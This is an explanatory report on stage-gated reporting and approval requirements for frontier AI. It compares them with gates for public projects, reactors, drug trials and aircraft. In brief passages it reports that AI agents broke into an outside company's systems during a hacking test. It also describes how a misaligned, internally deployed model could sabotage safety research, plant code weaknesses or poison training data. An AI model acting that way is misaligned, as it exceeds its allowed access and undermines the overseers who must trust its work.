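# Stage-gated reporting requirements for frontier AI development

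## The stages of building a frontier model and the kinds of gate

Stage-gated reporting is a form of regulation that requires a company building an advanced AI model to give a public authority certain information at set points, called stage gates, such as before training begins or before the model goes on sale. At some gates the company only has to hand over the information, while at others it must also wait or get permission before starting the next stage.

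Stage-gated reporting rules target frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Laws usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The same general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, so nobody can list or test all its uses in advance. The right place for a gate depends on how much the developer can know about the model by then and what harm could already have happened.

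### From plan to product

The developer first sets a budget, decides how large the model will be, collects and cleans the data, and buys or rents computing power ("compute"). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. At this stage there is no model to test or steal. The developer has a design, the test results of earlier models, and a forecast of how the new model will perform. The forecast is decent for average performance, which has tended to rise smoothly with more compute and data, but much weaker for particular abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an influential white paper, pointed to skills such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi that had appeared rather suddenly as models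 grew, though it noted that other researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are.

The next step is pretraining, the first stage of training and the one that uses the most data. The model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (the "weights") to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI used more than 100,000 of them at a site in Texas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and called this its largest training run ever (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). During pretraining, developers save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints, which they can test for early signs of dangerous abilities.

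Once useful weights exist, someone can steal them. A thief who copies them gets the product of the whole training run without paying for it. Running a trained model also costs far less than training one, so many more people could misuse a powerful model than could build it. Leaked weights can spread quickly. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMa model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. Meta had chosen to share those weights, but a thief can take weights before any release, so a gate placed just before release comes too late to guard against theft.

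Pretraining produces a "base model" with broad knowledge, which the developer refines in post-training. Post-training includes further training on chosen examples and, increasingly, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for outputs that people prefer or that a program confirms are correct, such as mathematical answers or working code. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, and they learn much of what they know about a model's dangerous abilities during this stage.

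Reinforcement learning can also do harm by itself, because the model now acts as well as answers. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI counted its frontier reinforcement learning runs among its highest-risk work, since they can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. Shortly before, in the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that plan and carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, while taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests. The model was not on sale, and no customer had misused it. People use the term "loss of control" for incidents like this. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, define it as people losing control, for a time or for good, of an AI system and the effects it has.

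Next, the developer usually begins *internal deployment*, which means using the model inside the company, before or without releasing it publicly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model as internally deployed if it carries out "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, even if outsiders can use it too. With these privileges, a misaligned model, meaning one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intended, could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison its successor's training data. Company insiders could also misuse a privileged model with nobody outside the company watching.

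Using a model for real work also reveals problems that tests miss. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that its pre-deployment tests had not caught. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access. The public learned of this only because OpenAI chose to publish it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that internal deployment comes before public release, so decisions made at that stage determine which products exist later and when. Those decisions will matter more if companies reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors with little or no human help. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at the leading companies still make the consequential go/no-go decisions.

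A company can release a model to the public by letting customers use it through a website or a programming interface while keeping the weights, or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations first. Release brings misuse by strangers at scale. It also brings a lot of new information, because users find abilities and faults that the developer never thought to look for. A developer that keeps the weights can act on this information by tightening filters or closing accounts, but a developer that publishes them cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

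The model keeps changing after release. Developers and customers train it further on specialized data, connect it to search engines and other tools, and write "scaffolding", software that lets it plan and act over many steps. Better phrasing of questions can also improve its answers, as users found when they simply told earlier models to reason step by step. Because the system in use a year later may do things that the tests before release did not show, Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat their risk assessments when significant new information about a model came in.

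In practice, these stages overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that AI agents blur the boundaries further, because testing before deployment is a poor predictor of how they will behave in use. Astra's last month before release shows this overlap. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model. On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August to train future versions of Astra, four days before it declared the current version fit for release in *Path to Astra* (2026). A law that says "before training" or "before deployment" therefore has to name an event with a date, such as the start of a particular run or the first use by staff. Otherwise, the developer will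 decide when it has reached the gate.

### What "scaling" means

AI researchers and developers use "scaling" to mean at least three different things. The oldest sense is a larger pretraining run, with a bigger model, more data and more compute. The second is more reinforcement learning on top of an existing base model. In the third, the developer lets a finished model use more computation on each question, typically by working through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

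The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone. This affects where gates should go, because a developer can take a base model that went through a gate last year, add months of reinforcement learning, and end up with a much more dangerous model without starting a new pretraining run. Extra compute at the time of use is even harder to catch because it requires no training. Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose how they divide that compute between internal and public models, because a company that uses a lot of compute to run a model in-house may be getting much more out of it than the size of the training run suggests.

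### Evaluations, frameworks and safety cases

Three kinds of document turn up at nearly every gate, and it helps to keep them apart.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially what could cause serious harm. It may be a set of exam questions, a hacking task in a closed environment, or a trial of how much the model helps a novice with dangerous laboratory work. A good evaluation draws out as much of the model's ability as possible, because a test that understates it can make a dangerous model look safe.

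A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for, which levels of capability it considers alarming, and what it will do if a model reaches them. These levels are called capability thresholds. In OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it. Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, was the first model it placed at that level.

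By December 2025 twelve companies had published such policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. The companies wrote these commitments themselves and can change them. Some companies now also write versions for legal requirements, but the coverage can be narrow. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to match Californian and European rules, applies its risk process to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

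A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Unlike a test report, a safety case requires the developer to conclude that, given what the model can do, releasing it to particular users under particular safeguards is acceptable, and to defend that conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends this requirement to development, so a developer would have to make its argument before training a system as well as before releasing it.

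### One bad result at three gates

There are three kinds of gate, which differ in strictness. At a report-only gate, the developer must file a report but may continue without a response from the authority. At a waiting-period gate, the developer may continue after a fixed time unless the authority objects. At an approval gate, the developer must not continue until the authority agrees.

The developer of a hypothetical model called Larch plans to release it on 15 March. In late February, evaluations show that Larch can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without human help. The company believes its filters will stop customers from using this ability. On 1 March, it files a report that gives the result and its reasons.

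If the gate is report-only, an official can't use it to stop Larch from going on sale on 15 March as planned. If the report alarms her when she reads it on 10 March, she can call the company, warn hospitals and power companies to prepare, or look for another law that applies. The company may face a penalty later if it lied in the report.

Suppose instead that the law sets a waiting period of 30 days. The company now has to hold Larch back until 31 March, and it can't release the model if the official objects before then. This works only if someone reads the report, understands it and acts in time. If the office has two engineers and nine reports to review, the 30 days run out and the company releases Larch despite the same bad result in the report.

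An approval gate has no such date. Larch stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so the company has to persuade the regulator that it should be released. The two engineers' heavy workload therefore delays the company, along with every developer with a harmless model in the same queue.

The three gates lead to different outcomes only when the company wants to proceed and the authority would rather it did not. A cautious company may stop voluntarily, as OpenAI did for a while with Astra under its own framework. If the evaluation had missed Larch's hacking ability, the company would have reported no such risk, and the authority would probably have approved the model even if its approval was required, unless it ran its own tests. Making a gate stronger also does not fix poor timing. An approval gate before *training* would have given the authority a veto over Larch, but the official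 would have had to judge a plan because there was no model to test yet.

### The early case for reporting

The argument for telling governments about models before release took shape in 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, including academics, policy researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper identified three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models spread quickly through open publication, imitation or theft. It argued that rules for particular uses of AI, such as in policing or medicine, would miss much of this, so it called for oversight from development onwards.

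They named three building blocks for this. Experts, companies and civil society would develop safety standards. Registration and reporting requirements would show regulators who was building what. Compliance would be secured by a mechanism such as voluntary certification, fines or licensing. They discussed licences for both development and deployment, which are approval gates at two different stages in this report's terms. They argued for a gate at the development stage because thieves can take a model before release, companies use models internally first, and some models may never go on general sale. Events in 2026 have supported the second reason. Still, they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, and warned that it could burden present-day models out of proportion to their risks. They also conceded that regulation can entrench the largest companies, which is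 a fair worry because several of the proposal's authors were employees of those companies.

In the summer of 2023, the policy researchers Helen Toner and Timothy Fist ran workshops with participants from industry, academia and civil society. They came away thinking that measures to improve the government's visibility into frontier development were ready to put into law, but that licences to train models and mandatory tests were not. Their reasons were that agencies lacked expertise, the field had no agreed set of tests, and heavy requirements might lead developers to build systems that fell outside the regulatory definition. They suggested that developers first report whatever tests they were already running, and that the government turn these into fixed requirements over time.

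*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out three goals for reporting: to make people in government and industry aware of new risks, to push developers towards safer practice, and to give policymakers enough information to respond. It proposed that details of current and upcoming training runs go only to government, because they are commercially sensitive. Information about risks, accidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports themselves. The paper acknowledged that some information fits both categories, such as a new method for keeping a model under control, which is both a safety measure and a trade secret.

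Kolt and colleagues' case rests largely on analogy with aviation, finance and healthcare, where reporting is long established, and on the plausible idea that companies behave better when someone will read their reports. It also depends on the body that receives the reports, which they wanted to be able to keep secrets, understand the technology and act independently on what it learned. They expected governments to need significant time and talent to build that capacity.

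## Stage gates in large public projects

Governments have used stage gates for decades to control the cost of laboratories, spacecraft, weapons and roads. These projects take years, and a government that cancels one partway through can't recover the money it has spent. So agencies and legislatures release the money in steps, and at each step a senior official decides whether the project should continue. Most of these are approval gates, but Congress has added reporting rules that apply between the gates when costs start to run over.

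### The Department of Energy's Critical Decisions

The US Department of Energy builds particle accelerators, nuclear weapons plants and facilities for treating radioactive waste. It calls its gates Critical Decisions and numbers them CD-0 to CD-4. The department's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026), known as Order 413.3C, sets the current rules. It replaced Order 413.3B on 5 August 2026 and applies in full to projects costing more than $50 million, or more than the legal ceiling for "minor construction" if that is higher.

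A project's cost determines who decides on it. The Deputy Secretary, the department's second-in-command, decides on projects costing $1 billion or more. An Under Secretary decides on those costing between $300 million and $1 billion, and the head of the relevant programme office decides on smaller ones. All of them can delegate. For the largest projects, a board of senior officials chaired by the Deputy Secretary first votes on a recommendation.

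At CD-0, a programme office has to submit a statement of the gap between what it can do now and what its plans require, along with a very rough cost range. The statement should not name a particular building or machine, so the office is free to consider several solutions. Approval lets the office begin conceptual design with its ordinary operating funds and request design money in a coming budget.

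For CD-1, the office compares the possible solutions and recommends one. It submits the comparison with a conceptual design, an initial risk assessment and a plan for buying and managing the project. People independent of the construction contractor must make the comparison. If the project costs $1 billion or more, or is the first of its kind, its critical technologies must have reached level 4 on a nine-level scale of technology readiness, which roughly means that the basic components work together in a laboratory. Approval releases the money for design. If the top of the cost range grows by more than half before the next gate, the office must reconsider its choice of solution and get a revised CD-1.

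CD-2 fixes the "performance baseline", which is the project's committed total cost, scope, completion date and minimum performance. By then the design must be well advanced, and for most nuclear facilities it must be at least 90% complete. The critical technologies in the largest projects must have reached level 7, meaning a prototype works in realistic operating conditions. The department's central Office of Project Management makes its own cost estimate for projects of $100 million or more, and reviews the whole baseline for those of $300 million or more. The department normally can't ask Congress for construction money until a project has CD-2 approval.

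CD-3 allows the office to spend that money on construction. The office submits the final design and updated versions of its earlier plans, and for the largest projects the Office of Project Management reviews whether the project is ready. Early approvals let the office start some work sooner. CD-3A lets it order parts with long delivery times, and CD-3X lets it pour concrete and put up steel once the design is mature enough. These exceptions save time, but the frame may already be built when the official decides on CD-3.

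At CD-4, the project team shows that the finished facility meets the minimum performance promised at CD-2, and the official approves its completion or the start of operations. Nuclear facilities also need a safety analysis and a readiness review. The signed approval must list the final cost, scope and date beside the original baseline, which makes it harder to call a project a success by comparing it with a later, looser baseline.

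Under the order, a project owner should never be the only one estimating costs at any stage, "given the inherent conflict of interest", and the second estimator should come from outside the line manager's chain of command. An office that wants its project approved has a reason to keep its estimate low, and the official at the gate usually can't tell a low estimate from an accurate one without a second one to compare it with.

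Projects also report monthly between gates. If a project can't meet its baseline, the approving official must terminate it or set a new baseline, after an independent analysis of what went wrong. The Deputy Secretary must approve the new baseline if the cost has risen by $250 million or by 50% of the original figure, whichever is less. A new baseline therefore needs the Deputy Secretary's approval once a $400 million project has overrun by $200 million (50%), or a $2 billion project by $250 million (12.5%).

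A programme office with more than five active projects past CD-2 can ask to make its own Critical Decisions if, over three years, it has completed 90% of its projects within 10% of their original cost and schedule. It must still file its documents and monthly reports, and the Deputy Secretary can revoke this authority. Defence nuclear facilities are not eligible.

### NASA's Key Decision Points

A NASA spaceflight project passes through gates called Key Decision Points, labeled A to F, from early concept work to the end of the mission. A review board independent of the project examines it before the main gates. NASA's associate administrator decides whether the most expensive or important projects can proceed, and the head of the relevant mission directorate decides for the others.

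Key Decision Point C is the most important gate for cost. It comes before final design and fabrication, and it is when NASA commits to a cost and a launch date. For large projects, NASA's policy is to set these so that the project has a 70% chance of meeting both. This gate approves the project as an investment, while a separate flight readiness review covers whether a particular rocket is safe to launch.

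Congress has attached its own rule to the commitment, in section 30104 of title 51 of the U.S. Code. The rule covers NASA programmes with an estimated life-cycle cost of at least $250 million. If the development cost is likely to exceed the baseline by 15% or more, or a major milestone is likely to slip by six months or more, NASA has to notify Congress and explain. If the development cost exceeds the baseline by more than 30%, Congress has to authorise the programme again within 18 months of NASA's report. If it doesn't, NASA must stop spending on the programme, except to close it down.

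If Congress does not respond, the programme ends, whereas under the waiting-period gates described earlier the developer may go ahead when the authority stays silent.

### The Nunn-McCurdy rules for weapons

Major US weapons programmes go through gates called Milestones A, B and C, which come before technology development, full engineering and production respectively. In 1982, Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy rule, named after its two sponsors, for programmes that become much more expensive.

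The rule looks at the cost of each unit, such as one aircraft or one missile. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) explains the two measures. One divides the total cost of development, procurement and construction by the number of units. The other divides only the procurement cost. A rise in either can count as a "breach", and the thresholds in the U.S. Code's *Cost growth definitions* depend on which estimate serves as the starting point:

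| Type of breach | Increase over the current baseline | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | at least 15% | at least 30% |
| Critical | at least 25% | at least 50% |

Reaching either of the figures in a table row counts as a breach. The law uses constant dollars, so ordinary inflation does not cause one. The second column is needed because the department can revise a programme's baseline. Without that column, a programme could grow by 14%, get a new baseline each time, and never reach the threshold.

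Suppose a programme promised aircraft at $100 million each and now expects them to cost $127 million in constant dollars. If it has never revised its baseline, the increase is 27% over both the current and the original baseline. The breach is critical because the increase exceeds the 25% threshold for the current baseline, even though it is well below the 50% threshold for the original.

If the programme had moved its current baseline to $112 million a few years ago, the new figure of $127 million would be only about 13% above that, and still 27% above the original. Neither increase reaches even the "significant" threshold, so the same aircraft at the same price would cause no breach. The department has to report a revised baseline to Congress, but the revision can still determine whether a later cost increase counts as a breach.

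Buying fewer units can also cause a breach. If development costs $2 billion and each aircraft costs another $80 million to buy, the total cost per aircraft is $100 million for an order of 100. If the department then buys only 50, the cost per aircraft rises to $120 million because the development cost is spread over half as many. That increase is a significant breach even if the engineers made no mistakes.

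The programme manager reports unit costs every quarter to a senior acquisition official in the army, navy or air force. If there is a breach, the department has to notify Congress within 45 days of the end of the quarter. For a significant breach, the department mainly has to explain the increase. After a critical breach, such as the one in the first example, the Secretary of Defense must find the root cause and estimate the cost of finishing the programme as planned, finishing it with reduced requirements, or using an alternative.

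The Secretary must then terminate the programme unless he certifies five things to Congress within 60 days of the due date for the report on the breach. Under section 4376 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, these are:

- The programme is essential to national security.
- No cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability.
- The department's director of cost assessment has found the new cost estimate reasonable.
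- The programme matters more than the programmes that will lose money to pay for it.
- Its management structure is good enough to control its costs from now on.

He must also send the analysis behind each point. If he does not submit the certification, the U.S. Code bars the department from committing more money to the programme's major contracts.

A programme that is allowed to continue must also go back through a gate. The Secretary must restructure it to address the cause of the overrun and withdraw its most recent milestone approval. The department generally can't sign new contracts for the programme until it receives a new approval. The law waives some of these requirements in certain cases, including when the breach results from a cut in the number of units.

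### Norway's outside estimators

Since 2000, Norway's Ministry of Finance has required that private consultants review the largest state projects before Parliament votes on the money. In 2005, it added an earlier review of the basic choice of project, such as whether to build a bridge, a tunnel or neither. The reviews originally applied to projects above 500 million kroner, and the government has since raised the threshold to 1 billion for most projects.

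In the later review, called QA2, the consultants do their own analysis of the cost uncertainty and give two main figures. The project has an even chance of costing no more than the first, P50, and an 85% chance of costing no more than the second, P85. Parliament usually sets the ceiling close to P85, but the agency running the project gets a target close to P50. If P50 is 2 billion kroner and P85 is 2.3 billion, the agency has to manage with 2 billion and ask its ministry for any of the 300 million held in reserve. This stops the agency from treating the reserve as part of its normal budget.

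### How well the gates work

Norway's record looks fairly good. Researchers in the Concept programme at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, who have followed these projects since the early years of the reform, found that roughly four in five completed projects stayed within Parliament's ceiling. That is close to the 85% expected from the way the ceilings are set, so the estimates seem reliable on the whole. It is weaker evidence that the reform made projects cheaper, because an agency can also stay within its ceiling if Parliament sets a higher one. Norwegian research on roads has also found that estimates can rise a great deal between the first proposal and the final vote, and a comparison that starts at the vote misses that increase.

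American weapons programmes have a much worse record. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the costliest programmes have consistently exceeded their cost estimates and schedules since 1990. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that, of the 72 major programmes with cost data, 46 had become more expensive in a year, by $122 billion in total, and 16 had become cheaper, by $47 billion. The average expected time from a programme's start to its first usable capability is now just over 12 years.

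These figures don't show what would have happened without gates. Still, there is good evidence that gates sometimes fail because officials let projects through too early. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025), a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND compared Air Force programmes that had extreme cost growth with those that had the least. The programmes with extreme growth had typically received Milestone B approval too early, so they began full engineering before they were ready.

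GAO found the same problem on a newer, faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which is meant to produce prototypes or usable equipment within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes GAO examined entered this route with immature technology. GAO counts most technology as immature below level 7 on the readiness scale, and some of these programmes had technology at level 3 or 4. Of the eight still on the route, seven have technology that remains immature. Another 11 programmes had not identified their critical technologies when they started. One of them, the Army's XM30 combat vehicle, took seven years to identify them, and several turned out to be immature.

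The F-15EX fighter entered the same route with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher, and reached full production within five years. It is a new version of an aircraft the Air Force has flown since the 1970s, so the comparison is a little unfair. But its record supports GAO's recommendation that programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately. The Department of Defense agreed with the recommendation.

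The fast route also lets expensive programmes avoid the older controls. GAO looked at 23 programmes on it, worth at least $49 billion. Most are large enough to count as major programmes, but by law no programme counts as one while it is on this route, so Nunn-McCurdy doesn't apply. One fast-track project, the Army's augmented-reality goggles, has produced nearly 10,000 units over eight years. Those units don't meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. Legis1 gives the programme's estimated cost as $1.8 billion.

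Congress also narrowed the definition of a major programme in a defence act of December 2025, which raised the cost thresholds so that fewer programmes face the strictest requirements (Holland & Knight, 2025). GAO gives the current thresholds as more than $1 billion for research and development or more than $4.5 billion for procurement, in 2024 prices. The higher thresholds save work on smaller programmes, but a $900 million development effort can now go badly wrong without causing a breach, unless its procurement costs or a decision by the Secretary bring it under the rules.

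### What happens after a critical breach

Cancellation is rare, even though the law makes it the default. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that GAO counted 74 Nunn-McCurdy breaches between 1997 and 2009. They involved 47 programmes, 18 of which breached more than once, according to GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*. At least those 18 must have survived their first breach, though some of the breaches were classed as significant rather than critical.

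There were 24 breaches in the ten years from 2012, half of them critical. That is about 2.4 a year, compared with 5.7 in the earlier period. The Congressional Research Service notes that breaches have been less frequent since Congress tightened the rules in 2009. The reform may well have helped, but since 2018 the count has also left out some expensive programmes because they took the fast route.

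The Secretary usually certifies programmes, but the department declined to certify the Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter in 2008, and the programme ended. Sentinel, a programme to replace the country's land-based nuclear missiles, had a critical breach in 2024 after its estimated cost rose by 81%, to about $141 billion. The department certified it a few months later and withdrew the programme's Milestone B approval, as the law requires. In the summer of 2026, the department was still restructuring the programme, according to Defense Daily.

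A gate can force a decision, but officials can still make the wrong one, as they did with OCX, the new ground control system for GPS satellites. The program had a critical breach in 2016, and the department certified that it should continue. By late 2025, it had been in development for more than 13 years and had cost more than $7 billion, and the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it. The Space Force terminated it in April 2026, ten years after the breach.

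One reason officials so rarely stop a programme is that the Secretary who has to certify it is also the customer who wants the weapon. *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight*, a 2025 advocacy fact sheet, objects that he can keep a programme after a critical breach however large the overruns, and that Congress hears about the problem only after costs have risen.

Many breaches come late, which makes this harder. GAO found that nearly 40% of the breaches between 1997 and 2009 came after the decision to start production. Among programmes that breached between 2012 and 2021, the share was more than half. By then, the department has paid for the development, the factories are running, and any alternative would have to start from nothing. A Secretary can honestly certify that no cheaper alternative exists, because earlier decisions have left none.

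The reports are still useful. A critical breach forces the department to find the cause, have its new estimate checked and say which other programmes' budgets will cover the overrun. Members of Congress can use this information to cut or change the programme themselves. But although the rule presumes termination, it has rarely led to it, and anyone who designs a gate should expect the same when the reviewer wants the project to succeed.

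### Control of the money

In all these systems, the reviewer's power comes from control of the money. If the Deputy Secretary of Energy refuses a CD-3, the contractor has no construction funds. Norway's parliament can decline to pay for a road, and NASA has to stop spending on a programme that has overrun by more than 30% if Congress does not renew it. The government can stop a project by withholding its money, without having to prove that the contractor broke a law or persuade a court to order a halt.

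Governments mostly can't use funding to control frontier AI projects. Developers pay for training runs with their own revenue and investors' money, so an official who doubts a planned run has no next payment to withhold. The government can refuse to buy the finished model, but that matters little to a company with millions of other customers. To stop the next stage, the government needs a law that forbids the developer to go ahead and an authority willing to enforce it against a company that has already paid for the chips.

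## How safety gates differ from project gates

Electric utilities, drug companies and aircraft makers also build mostly with private money. Congress therefore controls reactors, new drugs and aircraft by making it illegal to take certain steps without going through a regulator. These gates protect people outside the project, such as a plant's neighbours or an airline's passengers, and work differently from gates that protect a budget.

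### Reactors

A company that wants to run a nuclear power reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that neither builds reactors nor sells electricity. On the older of two licensing routes, the company must pass two approval gates. It first applies for a construction permit, with a preliminary analysis of how the plant could fail and what would contain the radiation. When the design is final, it files a full analysis and applies for an operating licence. The NRC can grant the licence only if it finds reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public.

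On the newer route, the NRC issues one licence for both construction and operation before building starts. The company still can't load fuel until the NRC finds that the finished plant meets the terms of the licence. The third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received its combined licence in 2012 and passed that check in 2022. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. That would shorten the wait, but companies would still need a licence.

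The NRC can also let a finished plant load fuel and run at up to 5% of full power before the government has finished reviewing the emergency plans for the surrounding area. At such low power, the core builds up far less radioactive material, and operators would have much longer to respond to a fault. The company uses the time to test equipment and train staff. It needs further permission to go above 5%, after which it raises the power in steps and runs tests at each one.

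The Shoreham plant on Long Island received a licence to run at up to 5% of full power in 1985, while its owner was still fighting the local county over whether people could evacuate in time. The plant never went into commercial operation, and in 1989 the owner agreed to close it. Limiting the tests to low power had kept the risk to the neighbours small, but the tests had still made parts of the plant radioactive, so a plant that had cost more than $5 billion also needed nuclear decommissioning.

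### First human drug trials

Before a company gives an experimental drug to people for the first time, it must file an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application contains the results of animal tests, a description of how the company makes the drug, and the trial plan, including doses. The trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or earlier if the agency agrees, unless the FDA puts it on "clinical hold". An ethics board must also approve the trial, and the volunteers must give informed consent.

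The FDA's part is a waiting-period gate, and the agency needs a reason to object. It can impose a hold if the trial would expose volunteers to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators aren't qualified, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. The last ground is important because it prevents a company from getting through the gate by leaving out awkward data and waiting for the period to end. A hold also reverses the default, so the trial can't start until the FDA lifts it, however long that takes.

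A first trial typically involves 20 to 80 people, which limits the damage if the reviewers miss something. In a 2006 London trial, an antibody called TGN1412 put all six volunteers who received it into intensive care with organ failure. British regulators had approved the trial, and animal tests had not shown this reaction. All six survived. Regulators later advised companies to leave time between dosing the first few volunteers, so that a bad reaction in one would stop the trial before the next received a dose.

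A company needs further trials and then FDA approval before it can sell the drug. The same drug therefore goes through a waiting-period gate when a few dozen people are at risk and an approval gate when millions could be.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each new aircraft design through a process called type certification. The manufacturer submits the design, and the FAA sets the "certification basis", the list of rules the design must satisfy. If existing rules don't cover a novel feature, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The manufacturer then proposes how it will show that the design meets each rule, for example by calculation, ground test or flight test.

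The manufacturer must show that the aircraft complies with the rules, and the FAA must determine for itself that it does. After the agency checks the earlier results, its own pilots fly the prototype. Before issuing the type certificate, the FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, including through dangers the rules don't cover. The manufacturer needs another approval to produce the aircraft and must report serious defects after delivery. The FAA can order repairs or ground the whole fleet.

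On large aircraft, a system failure that would cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The number comes from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them were caused by faults in the aircraft's systems, which works out to one every ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible system failures of this kind and divided the risk equally among them.

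No manufacturer could confirm by test flights alone that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. If failures happen at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Because e^(−3) is about 0.05, the manufacturer would need about three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that λ is below that limit. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would take more than 3,400 years to fly that many hours.

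Engineers therefore calculate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. If one sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation requires accurate data on how often the parts fail, and it underestimates the risk if one cause can disable both sensors.

### Comparing the two kinds of gate

| | Project gates | Reactor licence | First human trial | Type certificate |
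|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the loss | Taxpayers | People around the plant | Volunteers | Passengers, crew and people on the ground |
| What the reviewer measures | Cost, schedule and technical readiness | Ability to prevent and contain a release of radiation | Animal test results, doses and trial plan | Compliance with safety rules |
| Who must make the case | The project's sponsor | The applicant | The company, but the FDA needs grounds for a hold | The manufacturer |
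| What happens without a decision | The next money usually doesn't arrive | The plant can't run | The trial may start after 30 days | The design can't enter airline service |
| Who decides | Usually a senior official of the agency that wants the project | The NRC | The FDA and an ethics board | The FAA, partly through the manufacturer's employees |
| Whether a mistake is reversible | The government can cancel the project but can't recover the money | Operators can shut the plant, but contamination can last for decades | Doctors can stop the doses, but injuries may be permanent | The FAA can ground the fleet, but only after any crash |

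A company that risks its own money has an incentive to avoid failure, but it doesn't bear the whole loss when strangers get hurt. Its willingness to invest shows that it expects a profit, but is little evidence that the project is safe. Safety problems can also stay hidden for longer than cost problems. Overspending shows up in the monthly accounts, but a reactor with a faulty valve can run normally for years until something else goes wrong.

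Some American politicians want to put the burden of proof on AI developers in the same way. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, would bar companies from releasing new models unless they prove they have safeguards against the models' use in planning violence, according to NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026). At her request, GAO tested four common chatbots, and its undercover investigators got detailed instructions for a terrorist attack from each within about 12 hours.

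A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders could also change the default. It would require companies developing advanced AI to suspend that work until regulators had set safety requirements, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

The current federal review of AI models has little in common with the drug rule beyond the 30-day period. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes the review as voluntary, with confidential criteria. A drug company has to file and can't start while a hold is in force, whereas an AI developer can decline to take part.

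The government can use other powers against a private developer, even without a law written for AI. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. De Mooy accepts pre-release review of models as reasonable in principle, but wants published thresholds and fixed timelines so that a company can tell when the review applies. Without these rules, she argues, the outcome depends on officials' discretion and their relationship with the company.

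A developer that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model, much as the FAA can ground a fleet, but publishing the weights is irreversible. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in regulation, including the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release and of a power to stop a model.

### The Challenger launch

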